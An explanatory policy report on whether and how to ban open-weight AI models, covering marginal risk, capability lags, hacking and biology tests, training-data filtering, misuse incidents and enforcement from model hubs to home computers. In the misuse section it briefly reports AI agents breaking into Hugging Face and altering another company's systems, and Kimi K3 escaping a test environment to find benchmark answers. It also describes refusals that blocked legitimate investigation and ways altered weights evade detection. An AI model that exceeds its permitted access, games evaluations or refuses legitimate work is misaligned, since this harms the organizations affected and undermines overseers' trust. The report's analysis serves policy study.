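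| Group | Examples | Effect of freely available models on its business |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More customers who need chips to run models themselves |
| Hosting companies | Together AI, Fireworks AI | Models to sell access to without paying to train them |
| Companies that build products on models | Perplexity, Cognition | Lower costs and more choice of supplier |
| Sellers of closed models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Pressure to cut prices, and lost customers |
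| Chinese developers of open-weight models | Z.ai, Moonshot | Users abroad who may later pay for hosted versions |

Every company named in the first three rows signed the industry letter. Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. According to The Next Web, the alliance's founding story is the Hugging Face break-in. Z.ai's shares rose 33% after Fable 5 went offline. Some companies have interests on both sides. Google and OpenAI sell closed models and publish smaller open-weight ones, and Amazon rents out servers for both kinds.

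David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn that scrutiny of open-weight models could become regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models is some evidence against that suspicion, because a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. His support for compulsory testing is weaker evidence that he is disinterested, because Anthropic already tests its models before release and the requirement would burden it less than a small developer starting from nothing.

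## How much danger a downloadable model adds

Supporters and opponents of a ban disagree about how much danger publishing a particular model's weights adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. This added danger is usually called marginal risk. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no marginal risk by doing so, because thousands of videos already explain it.

Estimating the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights requires measuring what people can do with the model once its safeguards are removed, what they could do without it, and how much of the harm a hosted model's safeguards would have prevented. Suppose 1,000 people attempt some kind of attack, and 20 would succeed using search engines and textbooks, while 70 would succeed using a model without safeguards. If the only model this capable were a hosted one whose safeguards blocked four in five of these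 people, 30 would succeed, so publishing the weights would add 40 successful attacks. If the safeguards blocked only one in five, 60 would succeed and publishing would add 10. If people could already download an equally capable model, publishing another would add none.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed assessing open models this way in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, but concluded that the existing research wasn't sufficient to do it. Since then, testers have learned a lot about what the models can do, mainly in hacking, and much less about the other two measurements.

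### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one figure. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when no model scored significantly higher. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

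The "not significantly better" standard shortens the measured lag. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 started at least five months behind under the stricter rule. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

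Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low. Closed laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. The results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, are consistent with this. On a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private one that CAISI wrote, they scored 42% and 78%. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also describes closed models as more robust than open ones with similar scores.

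Government testers at UK AISI have used their own tasks to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. They gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack entire simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the networks it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's newest model, whose weights came out in November, matches a closed Anthropic model from June.

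| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 through most of 2025) |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

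### The time a ban would buy

Even without a ban, defenders have months to use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a comparable model. A ban extends this period only until someone outside its reach publishes an equally capable model.

A regulator that had blocked only Kimi K3.1 Pro would have gained no time, by the measure of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, while DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

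An American ban on publishing weights would probably have gained little time in 2026, because Chinese laboratories made the strongest open models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a November report that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. If China joined the ban, the delay would last until someone leaked or stole a model's weights, or a developer in a third country published its own. Nobody has a good estimate of how long that would take.

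Even a few extra months could help defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

### When the ability reaches a home computer

Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even stored at 4 bits per parameter, it would need more than sixty 24 GB graphics cards, so hardly anyone could run it at home.

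In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models of any size within a year. Its newer scores allow a rough check of that finding. In February 2026, the hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is small enough for such a card, scored 144.9. That was below the 147.3 that OpenAI's o3 had scored in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind. A copy compressed to 4 bits for home use would probably score slightly lower.

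If hacking ability follows the same pattern, a gaming computer would be able to run a model that hacks as well as Claude Mythos 5 did in June 2026 by about the middle of 2027. That is a big assumption, because Epoch's figure is for general ability, and carrying out a long attack on a network may depend more on a model's size than answering exam questions does. It seems no one has published a measurement of how long models on home computers take to catch up in hacking or biology. Such a measurement would show roughly when a limit on dangerous ability would start to affect the models people run at home.

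### Official tests of Kimi K3 and its successor

In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best closed models.

In one test, the models tried to build working attacks using 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running an attacker's own code on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

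In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended network without human help once someone had given it access. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten.

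By December the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had narrowed the difference. Martin reports that on a new simulated network with stronger security, it completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Claude Mythos 5 in two, which is effectively a tie with so few attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 narrowly failed to complete. Neither finished the institute's hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had. None of these networks had human defenders, so the results are weak evidence of what the models could do against a well-run bank.

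Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it. Hosted Claude and GPT models have safeguards against such requests, but testers usually have them switched off to measure the models' full ability. Comparing scores therefore understates the difference between what an ordinary criminal can get from Kimi and from the hosted models.

Price also affects marginal risk, because attackers can repeat a cheap attack. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. In UK AISI's July tests, a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

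Much less public evidence is available on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But the test did not check whether the answers were right. A model that confidently gives a would-be attacker a useless recipe would look dangerous on this test, even though it adds no danger.

The House Homeland Security Committee warns that the behavior and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The warning is a reason to test more thoroughly, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the danger.

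### Trials with people

Benchmarks test a model alone, while uplift trials measure how much better people do a task with a model than without it, and so account for what people could do anyway.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the most realistic biology trial, which took place in a laboratory between June and August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with leading AI models as well. The novices attempted five hands-on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

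The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but that difference could be due to chance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

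The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. By the usual sample-size approximation, a study with about 76 people per group can reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to about 23%, but not a doubling to 13%. A doubling would matter a great deal if many people attempted the work.

AI helps far more with written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with AI models to novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems related to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts who used only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert results were available. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, much as in the Oxford trial of medical advice.

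Earlier trials show how quickly the models improved at planning. In January 2024 OpenAI gave half of a group of 50 biologists and 50 students GPT-4 without safeguards. Accuracy on questions about making a biological threat rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, too little to be sure of any effect. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with internet access alone scored 25% on average, and those given Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%.

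The most likely reason the laboratory and written trials had different results is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that is hard to learn from text. A novice can read correct instructions for growing cells and still contaminate the dish. This is reassuring about complete beginners, but less so about people who have basic training and mainly lack knowledge or a plan. None of these trials tested such people in a laboratory.

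None of these studies set out to compare an open-weight model with a safeguarded hosted one, which is the comparison needed to measure marginal risk. One hint comes from the written-task study, in which 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards. If determined attackers also had little difficulty, publishing the weights would have added less danger than the uplift figures suggest. Safeguards on the leading hosted models have become stricter since that study.

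The trials' results also go out of date as new models are released. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, its results approximate what open-weight models could do around the end of that year. They don't show how much Kimi K3.1 Pro would help the same novices.

### Safeguards that survive publication

Because refusals are so easy to remove, researchers are trying to keep dangerous abilities out of the weights altogether.

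The main evidence for filtering the training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the biological-weapons experiment that Kim describes. Filtering withstood over ten times as much hostile retraining as safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the hostile retraining used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, and a better-funded attacker could use far more. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice biology questions, which reveal little about a model's ability to plan an experiment.

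Moonshot has since tried filtering on a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's in-house test, an unfiltered version solved 90.5% of tasks, the released version 81%, and the older Kimi K3 33.3%. Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and AISI's testers found the released model could still take over simulated networks.

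This is one company's test of one model, and it may understate what filtering can do because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from the existing Kimi K3. The result still fits the expectation that filtering would work less well for hacking than for biology.

A different approach, modular training, tries to confine a dangerous ability to one part of the weights. The developer could then keep that part for vetted users of a hosted version and delete it before publishing the rest. In his post on open weights, published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei calls Anthropic and AE Studio's recent research on modular training promising but gives no results. Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a related method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters, less than one ten-thousandth the size of Kimi K3. Relearning the subject took seven times as much retraining as it did after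 a standard removal method.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss more pessimistically in August 2025, assuming its safeguards would fail. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the test. The researchers trained one copy of the model to be as capable as possible at biological threats and another at hacking, and let the biology copy search the web. Both copies still did worse than OpenAI's hosted o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, the altered gpt-oss was at most slightly better at biology.

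That result is good evidence about gpt-oss in 2025 but weaker evidence about the future, because the weights will still be available and criminals may later have better training methods and tools than OpenAI's team had. The test also relied on benchmarks without human participants. Still, its method comes closer than most to measuring marginal risk.

### Misuse so far

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provides the clearest official evidence that attackers use open-weight models. On November 24, 2026, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attack software had become cheaper to run, largely because people could combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The resellers sell unauthorized access to hosted models, so the NCSC was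 blaming both open and closed models, and it did not say which attackers used more.

The agency also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new abilities. Opponents of a ban could quote this as evidence that marginal risk is low, but faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks can do a lot of additional damage without being new. In October, for example, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this, but few could do it so cheaply.

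The increase is recent. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that three weeks earlier, when the NCSC launched its annual report, experts had not yet seen exploitation of software flaws rise to match the surge in flaws that AI was helping to find. The two statements cover slightly different things, so they do not prove that anything changed in November.

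Several of the best-known incidents involved closed models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. Open models can behave similarly. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

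These cases show that keeping weights private does not prevent serious incidents. But misuse of a hosted model is much easier to discover, so the cases don't show that open models are safer. Anthropic caught the Chinese group by monitoring its own service, and then closed the accounts. If the group had run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, no AI company would have seen the attacks, and the victims might never have learned which model was used against them.

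There are almost no biological attacks to count. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. They are right about rare disasters, because two years without an attack would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an average of anything from zero to 1.5 attacks a year (3 ÷ 2). The record cannot confirm or refute an estimate like Ryan Greenblatt's, which depends on a rise of a fraction of a percentage point in the yearly chance of a pandemic. It would be more informative about hacking, which happens daily, if investigators routinely recorded which model the attackers had used.

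A full estimate of the added danger would also subtract the attacks that open models help to stop. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes the safety researcher Henry Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Neither has numbers to support his view. The Hugging Face investigation is a single case, and nobody seems to have run a trial that gives the same open model to attackers and defenders of ordinary organizations.

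### Results that should change minds

Repeating the laboratory trial with three groups would do the most to settle the argument over biology. The first group would have the internet, the second a hosted model with its normal safeguards, and the third a current open-weight model without safeguards. If 7% of the first two groups finished the work and 25% of the third did, opponents of a conditional ban would have to accept that publishing the weights adds serious danger. Around 60 people per group would be enough to detect a difference that large. If the second and third groups did equally well, supporters would have to accept that the hosted model's safeguards were preventing little, and that banning only open weights would not fix the problem. The researchers would have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. At least part of the study would also have to include people with some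 training.

For hacking, the most useful evidence would come from real incidents. If investigators identified the model used in several hundred attacks and found that most of the attackers used open weights because hosted services had blocked them, that would strongly support restricting the most capable open models. If most used stolen or resold access to hosted models, or switched easily between open and hosted models, the case for restriction would be much weaker, and policing the resellers would probably do more good.

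If a large model still lacked knowledge of biological weapons after determined retraining, even with a search tool, supporters of a ban would have less reason to fear its publication, and opponents could no longer say that a strict safety test is effectively a ban.

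## How a ban would be enforced

A government order that works on a cloud company may be useless against a hobbyist with a graphics card. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, pointed out in June 2026 that the government could stop American companies from hosting or using a model, but that this would not stop downloads. *Where the Weight Lies*, a November 2026 paper by Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, examined what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement one. Whether a ban can be enforced depends largely on how big the model is and how early the order comes.

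### The developer, before release

The most effective order forbids the developer to publish the model's weights. No copies are in circulation yet, so the regulator has none to track down and deals with only one company. The order fails only if someone leaks or steals the weights, or if another developer publishes a similar model. It also harms lawful users more than any other order, because they lose every harmless use of the model along with the dangerous ones.

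The United States cannot order the Chinese laboratories that make the strongest open models to stop publishing them, but the Chinese government can. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites reports that the Chinese government is considering export restrictions on these models, and suspects that the steady supply of highly capable free models is ending. The United States has some indirect influence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling products around them, so an American ban on those products would make publishing less profitable.

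### Model hubs

After a model is released, the government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to delete the model's page and refuse new uploads. Hugging Face could comply within hours. This would stop casual users and the many business systems that download models from the site automatically. It would not affect people who already have the file, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that copies circulate on other public sites and through torrents, which pass files directly between users.

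A hub could instead check users' identities and let only approved users download models. Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the core of open access. They would end anonymous downloads, and a student in Nairobi might find it harder to get approved than a company in Seattle.

Deleting a model's page also leaves the models derived from it online. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traces a family of 147 that started with one IBM model. Eighteen were made directly from the original, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantization, and other users then altered those. To ban the IBM model effectively, Hugging Face would have to find the other 146.

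### Recognizing an altered model

An exact copy of a model is easy to recognize by its hash, a short code computed from the file. Identical files always have the same hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash completely. Brian Fehrman, a host of the security podcast AI Security Ops, asks what would happen if someone altered only the last decimal place of some weights. The model would behave almost exactly as before, but its hash would no longer match. His co-host Ethan Robish replies that quantization does essentially the same thing, and home users quantize models every day to make them fit in memory.

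The law would therefore need to define a derived model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) offers a workable definition, under which a model is derived if it was made by further training, quantizing or merging another model's weights, but not if it only shares the same design or code. That definition leaves out distillation, because a model trained on the banned model's answers inherits none of its weights. It also sets no minimum, so a model with one percent of banned material mixed in would count.

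Finding the derived models is harder than defining them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) treats an uploader's own statement of which model they started from as the most reliable evidence of descent. That is reasonable in research, where uploaders have little reason to lie, but under a ban, the uploaders trying to evade it would not name the original model.

Researchers are developing "fingerprints" that identify a model's origin from its behavior or internal calculations. Older methods can badly misjudge which models are related. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, none of which was derived from another. One existing method treats two models as unrelated if their similarity score is below 0.5, but every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. In another test, a small Qwen model looked more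 like a separately trained model than like its own chat version. The paper's replacement method tracks how a model's calculations change from layer to layer. In the paper's tests, it reliably separated related from unrelated models, even after fine-tuning, quantization and merging.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) uses a different method, comparing the words that models consider most likely to come next after 250 fixed prompts. It still recognized models after 4-bit quantization. It was worse at identifying the parent of a fine-tuned model, ranking the true parent first in one of five attempts and second in the other four. Models trained separately on identical data also overlapped more with each other (0.48) than fine-tuned models did with their parents (0.39). A regulator relying on this test could accuse a developer of altering a banned model when the developer had only used the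 same public training data. But the test doesn't require access to the weights, so an investigator could use it on a hosted service that reveals the model's most likely next words.

Even a good test would produce many false alarms on a large hub. If a fingerprint test caught all 146 relatives of a banned model but wrongly flagged one unrelated model in a hundred, then on a site with 1.86 million models it would flag about 18,600 unrelated ones, more than 120 for every real match. The hub could reduce that number by first ruling out models of the wrong size or design, but people would still have to examine the rest.

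### Cloud and inference companies

Robish suggests forbidding companies to host the model for others, without restricting the weights themselves. He expects this to severely limit access to the largest models, because few users have the hardware to run them and foreign hosts would not have enough capacity for everyone who switched. Violations would also be fairly easy to detect, since a company that sells access to Kimi K3 has to tell customers that it offers the model.

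A ban would be harder to enforce against a customer who rents a bare server and loads the model privately. Cloud providers do not normally inspect what their rented machines are running. To find a banned model, they would have to search customers' files, which law firms and clinics pay them to keep private. A milder Commerce Department proposal, covered in ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*, would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities, but it never took effect. Investigators could start from a customer's name, but it would not reveal which model the customer was running.

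Liability rules could achieve much of what a ban would. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who opposed heavier regulation blocked the proposal. Since nobody can prove that a model has no hidden flaw, most cautious hosts would probably have dropped Chinese models rather than give the guarantee.

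A ban could cost lawful customers a lot. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $0.87 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs $50. A company that generates a billion tokens a month would pay $870 for DeepSeek and $50,000 for Fable. The models are not equally good, and a company that lost DeepSeek could choose something cheaper than Fable, so the increase would usually be much smaller.

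### Businesses that use a model

A company has lawyers, auditors, insurers and employees who might report it, so most companies would obey an order to stop using a model even if the government rarely checked. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) already advises companies to record the source, version, file hash, hosting location and owner of every model they use, and an inspector could ask for those records. A company could hide a model from outside regulators by running it in a data center with no internet connection, but its engineers would know and might report it.

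The difficult cases involve companies that are trying to comply. Writing for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, a Chinese model improved by an American start-up, or a derivative later hosted in Europe. These cases would affect many firms. Schnapper-Casteras cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders said open-weight models powered their products.

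The government can also influence businesses through its own purchases, without banning anything. A contractor that cannot use Chinese models on federal work may well stop using them on everything else, because running two systems is inconvenient. One of Axios's sources called the combination of procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure "slower and more durable" than a ban. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in October that Washington had taken roughly this course. It had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, although officials had threatened to do so.

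### App stores and device makers

Apple and Google could remove a Chinese developer's chatbot from their app stores, and banks could refuse to process payments to the developer. According to Tom's Hardware, these measures would work even though users could get around a block on the website with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location. Few people will go to much trouble to use a chatbot when a similar one is easy to get.

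These orders work only as long as the government is willing to enforce them. TikTok disappeared from American app stores in January 2025, when the law against it took effect, but President Trump suspended enforcement and it soon returned. The blog polispandit concludes that the problem was a lack of political will rather than enforcement.

App stores matter much less for local models. They could remove phone apps that contain a banned model, but owners of ordinary computers can install programs from anywhere. Apple or Microsoft could build a block into the operating system, but they would face the same difficulties as hubs in deciding which altered models to cover. People could avoid the block by running the model on Linux, which no single company controls.

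### Chips that refuse unapproved models

Some researchers would build the controls into the hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks throughout an AI chip so that it works only with a valid license. Later licenses could permit only specific weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and only authorized chips can decrypt them. Locking might keep a stolen model from running, but it does not restrict weights a developer has already published unencrypted.

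A chip could block models on a banned list or run only those on an approved list. A banned list would miss altered copies unless the chip could recognize them. An approved list would block those copies, but it would also stop a student from running a model they had just trained, or a hospital from running one it had adapted to its patients' language, until somebody approved it. The chip would also have to distinguish AI models from other large calculations on graphics cards, including games and scientific simulations.

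Hardware controls that could enforce a ban are not close to use in homes. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that hardware enforcement consists largely of policy proposals, not designs that engineers could build. *Embedded Off-Switches* says that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to displace old ones. The graphics cards now in people's computers have no such controls and could keep running today's models for many years. A check in the card's software would arrive sooner, but owners could choose not to install the update.

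Gomes favors building checks into chips but warns that governments could use them for other purposes, such as watching legitimate researchers, hurting commercial competitors or denying computing power to political opponents. He wants open standards so that no single company or country controls the system. Open standards would reduce the risk of a monopoly, but a chip that can report which model it is running would still be a surveillance device.

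### The person at home

The government can make it a crime to keep a model on a home computer, but it has no easy way to find out who has one. An internet provider can see that a customer downloaded 15 GB, but many video games are larger. A local model used offline sends nothing over the network, and its electricity use resembles that of gaming.

Reliable detection would require software on every computer that searched the owner's files and reported matches. In 2021, Apple announced a far more limited plan to check photos for known images of child abuse before they reached its cloud storage. It abandoned the plan in 2022 after security researchers and civil liberties groups objected. A search for banned models would have to cover the whole disk and recognize altered weights. The same software could search for anything else a government added to its list of banned files, such as leaked documents.

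Police could limit searches to the homes of people they already suspected. A possession offense such as Britain's would mostly work this way, with officers finding the model while investigating someone for another crime and adding a charge. This is useful against known criminals and requires no general surveillance, but it would rarely stop an attacker whom nobody suspected. Searching every owner would intrude on far too many harmless people. If 100,000 people kept a banned general-purpose model and ten of them meant to do harm, police would have to investigate 10,000 people for each one they wanted.

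A possession ban would have some effect even without searches. Many hobbyists would delete the model rather than risk prosecution, and online forums would stop helping people run it. But the ban would mostly deter people whose use was harmless.

### Two models banned a month after release

Suppose that Washington bans two open-weight models a month after their release, one with a trillion parameters and one with 30 billion.

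Copies of both models will survive a ban. At 100 megabits a second, a common home speed, the small model's 15 GB take 20 minutes to download and the large model's 500 GB take about 11 hours. Thousands of people could have copied either one within the month, and a portable drive can hold both.

The small model needs one consumer graphics card, while the large model needs twenty-one. If each card draws 450 watts, the twenty-one need about 9.5 kilowatts at full load, more than five ordinary American household circuits can supply. An enthusiast could instead run the large model on a specialized workstation, usually more slowly and still at considerable expense. Nearly everyone else uses it through a hosting company, which can switch it off the day the ban takes effect.

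| Layer | One trillion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Too late, except to stop new versions | Too late, except to stop new versions |
| Model hub | Main download ends; copies survive | Main download ends; copies survive |
| Cloud and inference companies | Most users lose access | Users without a suitable computer lose access |
| Businesses | Need costly servers that staff and auditors will notice | One employee can run it at a desk |
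| App stores | Apps for the hosted model disappear | Phone apps disappear; programs for computers remain |
| Chips | Future server chips might refuse it | Cards already in homes will run it |
| Home | A few wealthy enthusiasts | Anyone with a good gaming computer |

The government could end most American use of the large model without entering homes, but could do little about the small one. Epoch AI found that models for consumer graphics cards catch up with the best models within about a year, which suggests that small models won't stay harmless. A ban on the large model would not stop a developer from putting the same ability into a small one later, and the only good time to catch that model would be before its release.

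Even for the large model, the ban might not cut off the people it is meant to stop. A criminal gang can buy servers, and a foreign intelligence agency already has them. The ban would be more useful against an amateur who rents servers with a credit card, because they would have to find a host abroad that accepted the payment.

### How earlier bans worked out

In the early 1990s the United States controlled strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a license. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Netscape and Microsoft complied with the rules by selling foreign customers browsers with weakened encryption. The government had largely given up the controls by 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted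 the weakened encryption and that attackers could exploit it against ordinary users. Schnapper-Casteras cites the episode as a reason not to ban models.

The attempt to suppress DVD-copying code had a similar result. In 1999 programmers published DeCSS, a short program that decrypted DVDs. An American court ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to take it down, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001. By then opponents had printed the code on T-shirts, and free video players can still decrypt DVDs. But courts stopped two American companies from selling DVD-copying software, in 2004 and 2009, so it never became an ordinary product in shops.

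Files for printed guns spread even faster. In May 2013 the State Department told the group Defense Distributed to remove its plans for a plastic pistol, after people had downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The plans are still online. Governments have had more success controlling the guns themselves, because police can find physical objects. Japan, for example, imprisoned a man in 2014 for making printed guns.

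Control of illegal images of children has gone furthest. Large websites compare uploads with databases of known images, using software that recognizes resized or slightly edited copies. American companies have to report what they find, and they send tens of millions of reports a year. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets such images removed, says that Britain hosted 18% of the known material in 1996 and has hosted less than 1% since 2003. Much of it moved to servers abroad, so the total did not fall nearly as much.

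All four efforts worked better on companies than on individuals. The control of images had three advantages that a ban on models would lack: it had wide international support, the images had no lawful uses, and an altered picture remains recognizable. A 30-billion-parameter model that is legal in China and useful for writing software is more like PGP than like those images. A trillion-parameter model is partly like the printed gun, because having the file is not enough to use it, and the equipment it needs is easier for the authorities to find than the file.

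### Enforcing rules on advice

Advice rules have an advantage because a hosted chatbot has an operator that can change its answers. If one state banned legal advice from chatbots, the operator could block users there or give them a restricted version. It would probably estimate users' locations from their internet addresses. This usually identifies the right state, but it would make mistakes near borders, and users could get around the block with a VPN. The therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois this way, and Pornhub has withdrawn from many states that require age checks.

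An operator that cannot tell which users a restriction covers may cut off all of them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that when the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for customers worldwide. A user's state is much easier to determine than their nationality, so a New York law need not have the same result. But if several states set different limits for different professions, an operator might find it cheaper to apply the strictest limits everywhere, and a tenant in Ohio would then lose answers that Ohio allows.

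Refusals would also be imprecise, as were the safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's investigation. A filter for legal advice would have to distinguish a tenant from a law student with a homework problem about a tenant, even though both might type the same words. Refusing both would deny the student a lawful answer, but if the filter let both through, tenants would soon learn to describe their problems as homework.

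Lawsuits do not require the state to monitor anybody, because a court looks at one conversation after the fact and the user can supply the transcript. They work against OpenAI, which has money and an American address, but would do little about a free foreign website that has neither. A strict law could send some users to such sites.

Other users would turn to local models, though probably not many. Running Gemma 4 31B takes a good computer and some patience, and people who ask AI about their health because they cannot pay for a doctor are among the least likely to own a 24 GB graphics card. Many phones could run a model with four billion parameters, which takes only 2 GB at 4 bits per parameter, but its advice would generally be worse. People who switched to local models would also lose the operator's protections, such as a crisis-line banner for someone who mentions suicide.

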